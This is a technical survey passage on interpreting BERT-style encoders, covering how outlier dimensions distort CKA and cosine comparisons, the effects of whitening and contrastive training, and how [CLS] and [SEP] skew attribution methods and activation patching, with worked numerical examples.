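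Suppose two models each have 768 uncorrelated coordinates. One coordinate is identical in both and has standard deviation $s$, while the other 767 have standard deviation 1 and are unrelated between the models. As the number of inputs grows, CKA approaches $s^4/(s^4+767)$. For $s=10$, the shared coordinate accounts for only 12% of each model's variance, yet CKA is 0.93, which would make the models look nearly identical.

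CKA can also understate similarity. If the 767 ordinary coordinates are identical but only one model has the large coordinate, CKA is 0.27. Standardising the columns first would correct both results, giving about 0.001 in the first case and close to 1 in the second. In BERT, a coordinate that separates periods and [CLS] from other tokens could raise CKA if both models have one, or lower it if only one does. Recomputing CKA without special tokens and punctuation would be a useful check, since a high score that depends on them is weak evidence that the models represent words similarly.

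Timkey and van Schijndel suspect that rogue dimensions affected an earlier RSA study of decoders. Davis and van Schijndel (2020) found that the middle layers of GPT-2 and TransformerXL reflect human expectations about who caused an event, but that the final layers obscure this pattern. They measured vector similarity with Pearson correlation, which is about as sensitive to large coordinates as cosine similarity. Repeating the analysis with standardised vectors would show whether the final layers really lose the pattern.

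### Isotropy as a goal

The evidence is mixed on whether models would work better if their vectors were isotropic, as the success of these corrections might suggest. Timkey and van Schijndel cite Gao and colleagues (2019), who improved machine translation by adding a penalty for high cosines between word embeddings. But that penalty acts on the model's table of word vectors, not on the hidden vectors that researchers compare in BERT.

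Rudman and Eickhoff (2024), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested hidden vectors more directly by adding a term to the training objective that can raise or lower a version of IsoScore. Lowering the score, which makes variance less even across dimensions, improved results on most of the tasks and models they tried. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning can store the answer to a task in a few high-variance coordinates, since forcing equal variance would work against that.

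Stankevičius and Lukoševičius cite similar evidence from fine-tuned models, which became more anisotropic while their performance on sentence similarity improved. Removing the leading directions from these models hurt performance because those directions contained the most important information. A correction that helps with the original BERT can therefore worsen the performance of a fine-tuned version.

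Clustering is a useful test because it relies on the geometry of the vectors, without a trained classifier that could reweight them. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) applied several transformations to text vectors and measured isotropy and cluster quality after each. They found that anisotropy had only a limited effect on cluster quality.

Researchers have even less reason to correct the vectors for classification. When Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on film reviews from IMDB and on a five-way sentiment task, clipping changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) advises against whitening for classification. Whitening makes noisy directions as prominent as informative ones. A linear classifier could in principle undo full whitening, but in practice training limits its weights.

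There is still good reason to correct a cosine when one coordinate determines it, but these results mean that a higher isotropy score does not prove the corrected comparison is better. Standardisation gives every coordinate equal weight, although BERT does not use them all equally. To find which differences matter to BERT's predictions, researchers would need to weight each coordinate by its effect on the output, which neither raw nor standardised cosines do.

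### Models trained for similarity

Contrastive training avoids much of the problem by making similarity part of what the model learns. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) pass each sentence through BERT twice. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, gives two slightly different vectors, $h_i$ and $h_i^{+}$. The loss for sentence $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\cos(h_i,h_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(\cos(h_i,h_j^{+})/\tau\big)},$$

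where $j$ runs over all sentences in the batch and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.05. The loss falls when the two vectors of the same sentence move closer together and those of different sentences move apart.

A constant coordinate limits how far contrastive training can separate the cosines of matching and unrelated pairs. If it makes up 90% of every vector's squared length, the cosine is 1 for identical vectors and about 0.9 for unrelated ones. In a batch of 64 sentences, the loss is still 2.25, so training can lower it substantially by shrinking the coordinate. If the share is 45%, as in BERT's layer 11, the loss is only 0.001, which leaves little to gain from shrinking it further. Real sentences are harder to separate than in this example, but contrastive training does not necessarily remove every offset. It ensures only that the remaining geometry works for the comparisons in the training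 data.

Post-hoc corrections help much less when a model has already been trained for sentence similarity. In tests by Su and colleagues, Sentence-BERT, which is BERT fine-tuned on labelled NLI pairs, scores 77.63 on STS-B. Whitening raises this to 78.66 when fitted on NLI sentences and to 80.50 when fitted on STS-B sentences, gains of 1 to 3 points compared with 9 to 12 for the original BERT. On SICK-R, whitening fitted on the dataset's own sentences lowers the score from 74.84 to 72.54. Sentence-BERT learns from labels rather than from a contrastive loss, so SimCSE might respond differently. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* finds that the effect on sentence similarity varies between models, and conjectures that whitening helps only before fine-tuning.

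Stankevičius and Lukoševičius consider fine-tuning the most effective way to get good sentence vectors and recommend correcting raw vectors mainly when suitable data or computing power is lacking. Whitening is also still used for other purposes. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it to vectors of training examples before choosing which ones to fine-tune a language model on.

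A contrastively trained model can't substitute for BERT in interpretation, because fine-tuning changes the network and its well-behaved cosines therefore come from a different model. Researchers who want to know what the original BERT represents still have to correct its vectors, and the safest conclusions are those that hold under several corrections.

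## Attribution scores: how special tokens absorb credit

The same [SEP] token can get most of the credit for a prediction, none of it or a negative amount, depending on how a researcher computes the attribution scores. Attention rollout gives [SEP] a large share because it compounds the attention sinks of successive layers. Integrated gradients give it exactly zero or much more, depending on the baseline. Methods that track the vectors avoid some of these distortions. But tests of the most complete such method mask only words, so they can't show whether the credit given to special tokens is accurate.

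If a film review consists only of the word "great", BERT receives three tokens, [CLS] great [SEP]. A BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment uses the final [CLS] vector to classify the review as positive. An attribution to the input divides credit for that classification among the vectors that enter the network. The starting vectors of [CLS] and [SEP] do not depend on which word the review contains, so credit for these two tokens cannot explain why "great" gets a different answer from "awful". If [SEP] picks up information from "great" in layer 3 and passes it to [CLS] in layer 4, an accurate attribution to the input still credits "great".

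### How rollout compounds the sinks

In higher layers, the vector at the position of "great" is already a mixture of all three tokens, so attention to that position is not attention to the word alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. They average the attention weights of each layer $\ell$ over its heads to get a matrix $A_\ell$, add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results for all $L$ layers:

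$$\hat A_\ell=0.5A_\ell+0.5I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\hat A_1 .$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$.

Suppose that [CLS] and "great" each give 0.2 of their attention to [CLS], 0.2 to "great" and 0.6 to [SEP], while [SEP] gives 0.9 to itself and 0.05 to each of the others. With the tokens in the order [CLS], "great", [SEP], this gives

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1&0.3\\0.1&0.6&0.3\\0.025&0.025&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

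If two layers both use this matrix, [SEP] reaches the final [CLS] vector by three routes, through [CLS], "great" and itself. Its share is $0.6\cdot0.3+0.1\cdot0.3+0.3\cdot0.95=0.495$. The table shows how the shares change as layers are added, if every layer has the same attention.

| Layers | [CLS] | great | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.128 | 0.495 |
| 12 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.852 |

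[SEP] gains credit with each layer because it attends mainly to itself and so passes little credit to other tokens. Real attention differs between layers, but BERT's [SEP] tokens also attend mostly to themselves and each other.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from [CLS] to each input token. In the two-layer example, the flow is 0.7 for [SEP] and 0.225 for "great". [SEP] still scores 3.1 times as high as "great", down from 3.9 times.

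Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the last layer's rollout scores, 0.70 with attention flow and 0.29 with raw attention.

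For DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, Abnar and Zuidema used gradients as the reference instead. On 100 reviews, the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention. The different reference may explain part of the drop, and the sinks may too. In the example they plot from the six-layer model, attention is almost uniform in the upper layers, so rollout had little sink attention to compound there.

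Researchers still use rollout but interpret it more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of image transformers, points out that rollout traces contributions to [CLS] regardless of which class the model predicts. In the two-layer example, [SEP] would get 0.495 whether the class being explained was "positive" or "negative".

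### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate $k$ of token $i$'s embedding, $e_{ik}$, by the rate at which the output $y$ changes with that coordinate. The sum of these products is the token's score, which can be positive or negative. Many researchers take the norm of the products instead, which discards the sign.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $b$ to the real input $e$. With $m$ steps, the score of a coordinate is

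$$(e_{ik}-b_{ik})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_{ik}}\Big|_{\,b+\frac{c}{m}(e-b)} .$$

With enough steps, the scores of all tokens should sum to the difference between the outputs for $e$ and $b$. If the baseline keeps [CLS] and [SEP], the first factor is zero for both tokens, so their scores are zero however the model uses them. If the baseline replaces them with padding or zero vectors, the two tokens can receive credit for everything the model cannot do without them.

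A toy model shows how much this matters. Its output is $y=3cws$, where $c$, $w$ and $s$ represent [CLS], the word "great" and [SEP], and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The output is zero if any of the three is absent.

| Method | [CLS] | great | [SEP] | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, special tokens kept | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

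Gradient times input counts the full output once for each token the output depends on. For the same model, the special tokens get two thirds of the credit with the empty baseline and none with the other.

A baseline that keeps the special tokens compares "great" with a blank review, which is usually the comparison needed to explain a sentiment prediction. Removing them compares the review with an input unlike anything in BERT's training data, so part of the credit reflects how the model behaves on malformed input. However, when the baseline keeps [CLS] and [SEP], they score zero even if the prediction depends on them, so those scores are not evidence that the tokens are unimportant.

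Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compare their own method with integrated gradients, using a baseline that replaces every token except [CLS] and [SEP] with [MASK]. This baseline is sensible for ranking words, but it makes comparing the two methods' special-token scores meaningless, because only their own method could give those tokens any credit.

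### Why credit disappears at LayerNorm and attention

An attribution method conserves relevance if each layer passes down as much credit as it receives from above. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that gradient times input never conserves relevance at a LayerNorm, and that the loss is worst when the constant in the denominator is small compared with the variance. The paper describes the result as a relevance collapse.

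The reason is simple. Leaving out the tiny constant, LayerNorm gives the same result for $x$ and $2x$, because doubling the vector doubles both $x-\mu$ and $\sigma$. Stretching $x$ therefore has no effect on the output:

$$\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_k}=\frac{d}{dt}\,y(tx)\Big|_{t=1}=0 .$$

The scores of a vector's 768 coordinates sum to zero, however important the vector is. BERT applies LayerNorm after every residual addition, so this happens on every path through the network. The norm of these scores is not zero, but it does not measure the vector's share of the prediction.

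A zero baseline causes a related failure if it replaces the summed embeddings before BERT's first LayerNorm. Every point on the path except the start then gives the same output as the real input. At a fraction $t$ of the way, the gradient is $1/t$ times its final value. With 100 steps, integrated gradients therefore equal gradient times input multiplied by about 5.2, and the ranking of [CLS], "great" and [SEP] does not change at all. (If the baseline sets only the word vectors to zero and keeps the position and segment vectors, the path is no longer a simple rescaling.)

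Attention breaks conservation in another way, because its weights depend on the same vectors as its values. Let $u_j$ be the effect of token $j$'s value vector on the output, and let $z=\sum_j\alpha_j u_j$ be the effect of the whole head. Scaling all hidden vectors by $t$ multiplies the values by $t$ and the attention scores $s_j$ by $t^2$, if one leaves out the biases. The total relevance at the head's input is therefore

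$$z+2\sum_j\alpha_j s_j\,(u_j-z),$$

where conservation would require $z$ alone.

Suppose that [CLS] attends to [CLS], "great" and [SEP] with scores of 0, 0 and 1.1, which give weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Only "great" has a useful value vector, with $u=1$. The head then pushes the output toward "positive" by 0.2, but the total relevance under gradient times input is −0.06. Half of the difference is negative credit for [SEP], because a higher score for [SEP] would take weight away from "great". The other half is assigned to [CLS] as the attending token. Gradient times input therefore reflects the sink's diluting effect, but the relevances no longer add up to the head's contribution.

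An outlier dimension could change these attribution scores without changing the prediction. Suppose a coordinate with the same value in every token adds 5 to all three attention scores, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. The credit that [CLS], "great" and [SEP] receive through their keys still changes from 0, 0 and −0.13 to −0.20, 0.80 and −0.73. This is an inference from the formula, and the size of the effect in BERT would have to be measured.

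### Decompositions that track vectors

Several methods replace attention weights with the vectors that tokens actually contribute. They differ in how much of the network they cover and in how they combine layers:

| Method | Parts of the model | Score within a layer | Combining layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Attention weights, fixed residual | Weight | Matrix product |
| Kobayashi et al., 2021 | Attention, residual, first LayerNorm | Norm | None |
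| GlobEnc | The same, plus second residual and LayerNorm | Norm | Matrix product |
| ALTI | Attention, residual, first LayerNorm | Distance to the output | Matrix product |
| DecompX | Whole encoder and classifier | Full vector | Vectors passed on |

Taking value vectors into account reduces the credit given to a sink whose vector is short. Suppose the transformed vector of [SEP] has a norm of 0.5 and those of [CLS] and "great" have norms of 4. If we multiply each attention weight by the norm of the corresponding token's vector, rescale each row to sum to one and then apply rollout, the two-layer share of [SEP] falls from 0.495 to 0.133 and that of "great" rises from 0.128 to 0.308.

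Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their earlier norm analysis to the residual connection and the LayerNorm that follows attention. If the input to LayerNorm is a sum of contributions $y_j$, then

$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j y_j\Big)=\sum_j\gamma\odot\frac{y_j-\mu(y_j)}{\sigma}+\beta ,$$

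where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the whole sum. The parts add up exactly to the output, apart from the bias $\beta$. However, removing a token would also change $\sigma$, so the size of its part does not predict the effect of removing it.

They used this to measure the mixing ratio, the share of a token's new vector that comes from other tokens. For BERT-base on Wikipedia text, it averaged 18.8%, compared with 48.6% under rollout's fixed formula. Rollout thus assumes more than twice as much mixing between tokens as the norms suggest. If each token in the two-layer example took only 18.8% from the others, the share of [SEP] would fall from 0.495 to 0.24, but the share of "great" would also fall, from 0.13 to 0.09. The remaining 0.67 would go to [CLS], whose starting vector is the same for every review.

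These figures measure how vectors mix. They do not establish whether the scores explain predictions, because the classifier's output might depend on a small contribution from "great" and not on a large one that [CLS] makes to itself.

### GlobEnc and the two LayerNorms

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) adds the second residual connection and LayerNorm and combines the layers by rollout. It leaves out the feed-forward network's direct contribution because the network's activation function is not linear. Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and tested how well the scores for the final [CLS] vector correlated with gradient times input. The table shows the average rank correlations on the SST-2 and MNLI validation sets.

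| Scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed residual | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Norms, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| The same, plus both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Adding the first LayerNorm to the analysis sharply reduces the agreement, and adding the second restores it. To explain this, Modarressi and colleagues examined the LayerNorm gains and biases and found that the extreme values of the two LayerNorms have a strong negative correlation across layers. They speculate that the effects of the two LayerNorms partly cancel out.

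This would make sense arithmetically. If a contribution has 767 coordinates of size 0.1 and one of size 1, the large coordinate makes up 12% of its squared length. A gain of 5 on that coordinate raises its share to 77%, so the norm mostly measures one coordinate. A gain of 0.2 on the same coordinate in the next LayerNorm would undo this. Since outliers in BERT tend to occur at [SEP] and punctuation, an analysis that stopped after the first LayerNorm could easily overstate the contribution of those tokens.

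But the researchers measured the gains and biases, not how the outliers affect the attribution scores. One could measure this effect by repeating the analysis with only the first LayerNorm and leaving the outlier coordinates out of the norm. If the correlation on SST-2 rose from −0.21 back to about 0.73, the outliers would be the cause of the drop.

Special tokens may also affect the correlations directly. GlobEnc scores every input token, and the comparison seems to include [CLS] and [SEP]. SST-2 reviews average about 25 tokens. If two methods ranked 23 words in the same order, but one put the two special tokens at the top and the other put them at the bottom, their rank correlation would be 0.56. With eight words instead of 23, it would be 0.03. Reporting the correlation with and without special tokens would show how much of GlobEnc's advantage comes from how it scores the words.

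Gradient times input is also a questionable reference because it fails at LayerNorm and attention. A high correlation with it therefore shows that the two methods agree, not that either is right.

### ALTI and DecompX

Ferrando and colleagues object to measuring contributions by their norm. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each contribution $T_{ij}$, from token $j$ to position $i$, is to the output $y_i$ of the attention block:

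$$c_{ij}\propto\max\big(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_{ij}\rVert_1\big).$$

The subscript 1 means the sum of absolute values. If the contributions are (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the output is (2, 1). The contributions are at distances 2 and 3 from the output, whose length is 3, so the first gets all the credit and the second gets none. Scoring by norm would also give the second some credit, although it partly cancels the first.

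ALTI uses absolute values because squaring gives outlier dimensions too much weight. If one coordinate has size 5 and the other 767 have size 0.1, the large coordinate accounts for 77% of the squared length but only 6% of the sum of absolute values. The claim that this affects BERT's attribution scores is an inference from earlier studies of outlier dimensions. ALTI also replaces length with distance, so it is unclear from its results alone which change helped.

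Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the highest-scoring 5 to 50% of tokens and, separately, by keeping only those tokens. They report that it beat the other methods with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sentiment datasets and a grammar task. The differences were small on short sentences and larger on long reviews.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) abandons rollout, which reduces each contribution to one number per layer and loses the contribution's direction. DecompX keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and passes all of these vectors through the next layer. In the review, the final [CLS] vector is the sum of three vectors, one each from [CLS], "great" and [SEP].

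The activation function in the feed-forward network does not preserve sums, so DecompX multiplies all parts of a value by the same ratio of output to input. For example, if a value of 2 has parts 3 and −1, and the function turns 2 into 1.95, the parts become 2.93 and −0.98. They still sum to the correct result, but this is only one of many ways to divide it. DecompX then carries the parts through the classifier to give each token a score for a class. Scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the model's output for that class.

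Biases are harder to divide among tokens because they belong to no token. DecompX splits each bias $b$ in proportion to $|b\cdot z_k|$, where $z_k$ is token $k$'s part of the vector. LayerNorm biases are extreme in the outlier dimensions, so tokens with large values there could receive much of the bias. This effect on the scores is not established without checking how they change when the outlier dimensions' share of the bias is withheld.

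### What masking tests leave out

To test DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks and replaced the highest-scoring tokens with [MASK]. If a method finds the words that matter, masking them should reduce accuracy quickly. The table shows accuracy averaged over masking rates, so lower is better. HateXplain is a hate-speech dataset.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
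|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 67.14 | 48.07 | 64.93 | 47.65 |
| ALTI | 57.65 | 45.89 | 63.85 | 43.30 |
| Gradient times input | 66.69 | 44.21 | 62.93 | 46.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.48 | 40.80 | 61.12 | 45.19 |
| DecompX | 40.80 | 32.64 | 57.50 | 38.71 |

DecompX performs best on every task. Keeping only the 10% of tokens that it scored highest lowered SST-2 accuracy by 2.64 points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the next best vector method and 15.6 for the best gradient method. GlobEnc is worse than gradient times input on all four tasks in the table, although it agreed well with gradients in the GlobEnc paper's own evaluation.

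Some of this advantage comes from including the classifier. Without it, DecompX has to use norms, and masking its top-scoring tokens on SST-2 lowers the probability of the predicted class by only 0.288 on average, compared with 0.627 for the full method and 0.307 for GlobEnc. On MNLI, DecompX beats GlobEnc even without the classifier, by 0.591 to 0.498. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to integrated gradients. Modarressi and colleagues used about ten steps (a step size of 0.1), where Ferrando and colleagues used 100, and they reduced the gradient scores to norms, which have no sign.

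The test does not evaluate the scores of special tokens. Modarressi and colleagues note that they cannot remove [CLS] and [SEP] from the input, so the importance of these tokens does not affect the results. If DecompX gave "great" a score of 2.5 and [SEP] a score of 0.2, raising the [SEP] score to 20 would not change any number in the table.

In an MNLI example from the DecompX paper, leaving out the biases gives [SEP] disproportionate weight, which the paper says DecompX corrects. The paper assumes that [SEP] is "presumably less influential". This is plausible, but its test can't confirm it. Leaving out the biases even improves the masking results slightly on three of the four tasks. The biases may still belong in the explanation, since the scores do not add up to the output without them.

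### Dropping the special tokens

A common remedy is to delete the scores of [CLS] and [SEP] and rescale the others so they sum to one. Pande and colleagues cite two studies of attention that ignored these tokens because they are artificial additions to the sentence. Rogers and colleagues object that ignoring them is unwarranted if they matter at inference, and this objection also applies to attribution scores.

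The best defense of deleting the scores of [CLS] and [SEP] is that the model still runs on the complete input. Rescaling positive scores also leaves the order of the words unchanged, so readers can still tell which word in a review mattered most. The starting vectors of [CLS] and [SEP] contain no information about the words, so their scores could not help explain the difference between "great" and "awful".

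This reply does not apply to single-layer attention maps, where deleting the entries for [CLS] and [SEP] removes a route by which "great" may reach the prediction. For the same reason, the order of operations changes the scores. Removing [SEP] from the finished two-layer rollout and rescaling gives "great" 0.25 and [CLS] 0.75, while removing [SEP] from each attention matrix before multiplying gives "great" 0.375.

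Rescaling also hides differences between reviews. Suppose that in one review the special tokens get 0.90 of the credit, "great" gets 0.06 and "film" gets 0.04, while in another the shares are 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. After rescaling, both reviews show 0.6 for "great" and 0.4 for "film", although the words get eight times as much credit in the second.

Normalizing is even more misleading with signed scores, because they can nearly cancel. If "great" has 2.0 and "film" has −1.9, dividing by their sum turns them into 20 and −19. With DecompX or integrated gradients, it is safer to leave the scores as they are and report the special tokens' total separately, so readers can see how much of the output the words account for.

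### What a score on [SEP] might mean

A high score on [SEP] has at least four possible explanations. [SEP] may be a sink that only absorbs attention, a fixed marker the model uses to locate the end of a text, or a store of information about the segment. The score may also be an artifact of the baseline. A store of information can produce a high score in a single-layer attribution, but it should not in an attribution to the input, where the credit belongs to the words that supplied the information.

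Changing the baseline is the easiest check. If the score on [SEP] is large with a padding baseline but small with several others that also replace [SEP], it depends mainly on the choice of baseline. Baselines that keep [SEP] can't be used for this check because they always give it a score of zero.

Testing the other explanations requires changes inside the model. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces a method suited to this, Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change. The attention weights stay the same, so a pure sink keeps absorbing attention. According to the DecompX paper, the method measures the change by cosine distance, which outlier dimensions could distort. Measuring the change in the model's prediction instead would avoid this distortion.

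Two more interventions complete the test. One replaces the value vectors of [SEP] with those from another review of the same length, and the other blocks attention to [SEP] so that the softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens. The table shows whether each intervention should change the prediction if only one of the explanations is true, taking each explanation in turn.

| Role of [SEP] | Values set to zero | Values from another review | Attention blocked |
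|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed marker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Store of segment information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None (baseline artifact) | No | No | No |

Real results will be less clear-cut, because [SEP] can have different roles in different heads, and other tokens may become sinks when attention to [SEP] is blocked. The interventions should therefore cover single heads as well as whole layers. They should also cover many inputs, since one review may be so clearly positive that no change to [SEP] could alter the prediction. Measuring the change in the output score rather than the predicted class would reveal smaller effects.

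For "great", the most informative comparison is between zeroing [SEP]'s values and blocking attention to it. If only blocking changes the output, [SEP] affects the prediction without adding anything to the sum that DecompX divides up. A low score for [SEP] would then correctly describe its contribution, but would not show that the model could do without it.

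## Activation patching: special positions, large coordinates and LayerNorm

Activation patching can miss a token that BERT depends on. For example, if [SEP] has almost the same vector in two runs, copying it from one run to the other changes almost nothing. Patching a large coordinate to zero can also make that coordinate seem more important than it is, because the next LayerNorm enlarges the other 767. Both errors follow from BERT's equations, but a short literature search found no study that measures them in an encoder. The search did find encoder experiments with other aims, one of which shows how a misplaced filler word can change which attention heads seem to matter.

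### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Take the earlier sentence pair with its last word masked:

[CLS] the man went to the store [SEP] he bought a gallon of [MASK] [SEP]

This is the clean input, for which BERT should predict "milk". The corrupted input has "garage" instead of "store", which makes "gas" more likely. Let $m$ be the model's score for "milk" minus its score for "gas", and suppose $m$ is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run.

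The patched run starts from the corrupted input, but at one point, such as the position of "garage" after layer 3, the saved vector from the clean run replaces the current one. The normalised effect of the patch is

$$E=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

If $m$ rises from −1 to 2, then $E$ is 0.75, so this one vector restores three quarters of the difference.

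Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient for a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose that after layer 3, the vectors of "store" and the first [SEP] both carry the location, and the model needs only one of them. Denoising either position restores "milk", but noising either one alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the location.

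Some patching results follow from the architecture alone. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at "store", so a patch there restores everything and a patch anywhere else has no effect. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at [MASK], so patching that position has an effect of 1 and patching any other has an effect of 0. Patching can therefore show which route the information takes only in the layers in between.

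### A null result at [SEP]

A patch at [SEP] can have an effect only if the [SEP] vector differs between the runs. BERT's [SEP] tokens attend mostly to themselves and each other, so replacing "store" with "garage" may hardly change them. The patched run would then still give $m\approx-1$. Yet if the heads use [SEP] as an attention sink, blocking attention to it could change the prediction considerably. This is an inference, because apparently no one has measured how much [SEP] vectors vary between such runs.

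A simple measure of how much the corruption changes [SEP] is the distance between the clean and corrupted [SEP] vectors, divided by the typical distance between [SEP] vectors from unrelated texts. The coordinates should be standardised first, so that one outlier does not determine the result. If the ratio is 0.02, a null result from patching [SEP] is almost no evidence about whether BERT needs the token. Patching in a [SEP] vector from an unrelated text of the same length would be a stronger test of the token's contents, though not of its role as a sink.

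The closest published evidence comes from Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied TAS-B, a DistilBERT-based search model with six layers of 12 heads each. It encodes queries and documents separately and ranks documents using the [CLS] vectors. Chen and colleagues appended a query word to each document, such as "snowfall" for the query "average snowfall nyc", and the neutral word "a" to a baseline copy. They patched activations from the first version into the second and grouped the effects by token type.

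In the earlier layers, patching the added word or existing copies of it raised the ranking score. In the last two layers, patching [CLS] raised it instead. Chen and colleagues do not discuss an effect of patching [SEP], but they find that in early layers unimportant words attend heavily to [SEP] while repeated query words do not. They interpret this attention as a no-op for the unimportant words.

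Head 2.3 fits this interpretation poorly. In this head, the added query word attends almost entirely to [SEP], yet patching the head raises the ranking score substantially. The head may affect the score through other positions, or [SEP] may contribute more than a no-op would. Even the attention pattern is uncertain, because a replication of the study describes the head as attending to [CLS] in its text but to the separators in a figure caption. Patching only the value vector of [SEP] within this head would help test whether [SEP] contributes, provided that the vector differs between the two documents.

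### Reading credit at [CLS]

[CLS] poses the opposite problem, because patching it can have a large effect that reveals little. Patching a decoder's constant first token has no effect, but BERT's [CLS] vector can differ between the runs after the first layer. If a model computes its output from the final [CLS] vector, patching that vector restores the entire difference in output, wherever in the network the relevant computation took place. The shift to [CLS] in TAS-B therefore has to happen at some layer, and the informative result is that it happens in the last two.

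*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025; conference version titled *Pathway to Relevance*) instead traced information backward from [CLS]. BM25 is a classic search formula that scores documents higher for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. The paper studied MiniLM, a 12-layer cross-encoder that processes the query and document together as one input, separated by [SEP], and computes a relevance score from [CLS].

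Path patching isolates one connection between a sending and a receiving component. It inserts the sender's activation from a different run and freezes everything else, so that only the receiver responds. It then inserts the receiver's new activation into a further run to measure its effect on the output. Unlike an ordinary patch at [CLS], path patching can identify which heads supplied the information.

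Four heads in layer 10 had the largest direct effects, each raising the ranking score by more than 30%. In these heads, [CLS] attends to query words. Tracing further back led to 13 heads in layers 0 to 8, in which words attend to identical or similar words. These measurements locate the computation much better than a late effect at [CLS] would.

Lu and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the 13 heads with their means. The average score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with an extra query word, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for documents with a related word instead. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 7.1 points to 0.2. This is consistent with the model losing its ability to match words, but a model that had broken down more generally might also give every document a low score. Ablating 13 other heads would help to distinguish these explanations, but the preprint reports no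 such control.

### Lengths, fillers and unstable scores

Patching usually relies on each position having the same role in both runs. In the example, position 7, counting from zero, holds the first [SEP]. If the corrupted input had "grocery store" instead of "store", position 7 would hold "store", and the patch would replace that noun's vector with the one for [SEP]. Matching [SEP] with [SEP] avoids this, but the copied vector still carries the position embedding from its original position. The paired inputs must therefore have the same number of tokens. Matching word counts doesn't guarantee this, because WordPiece may split one of the replacements into several tokens.

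The filler word in TAS-B's baseline documents serves this purpose, and an error in its placement is the best measured example of what can go wrong. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) found that the original code put the filler in a different place from the one the original paper described. Correcting the placement moved much of the effect from existing copies of the query word to the added copy. Van Marken and Petcu identified three important heads, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3, whereas Chen and colleagues had also included 3.8.

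A misplaced filler shifts every token between the wrong and the right place by one position. A patch may then copy each token's activation into its neighbour, which could explain the change, although van Marken and Petcu do not test this. They call the new result more precise, but a shorter list of heads is not necessarily better. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits (sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour) from decoders performing a copying task. The circuits varied with how common the copied words were, but a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Similarly, head 3.8 could drop off the list without any difference in how TAS-B works.

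Position affects the results even when the lengths match. Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 had positive effects when the query word and the filler were at the end of the document, but negative effects when they were at the start. Experiments that add a word in only one place therefore cannot establish a head's general role.

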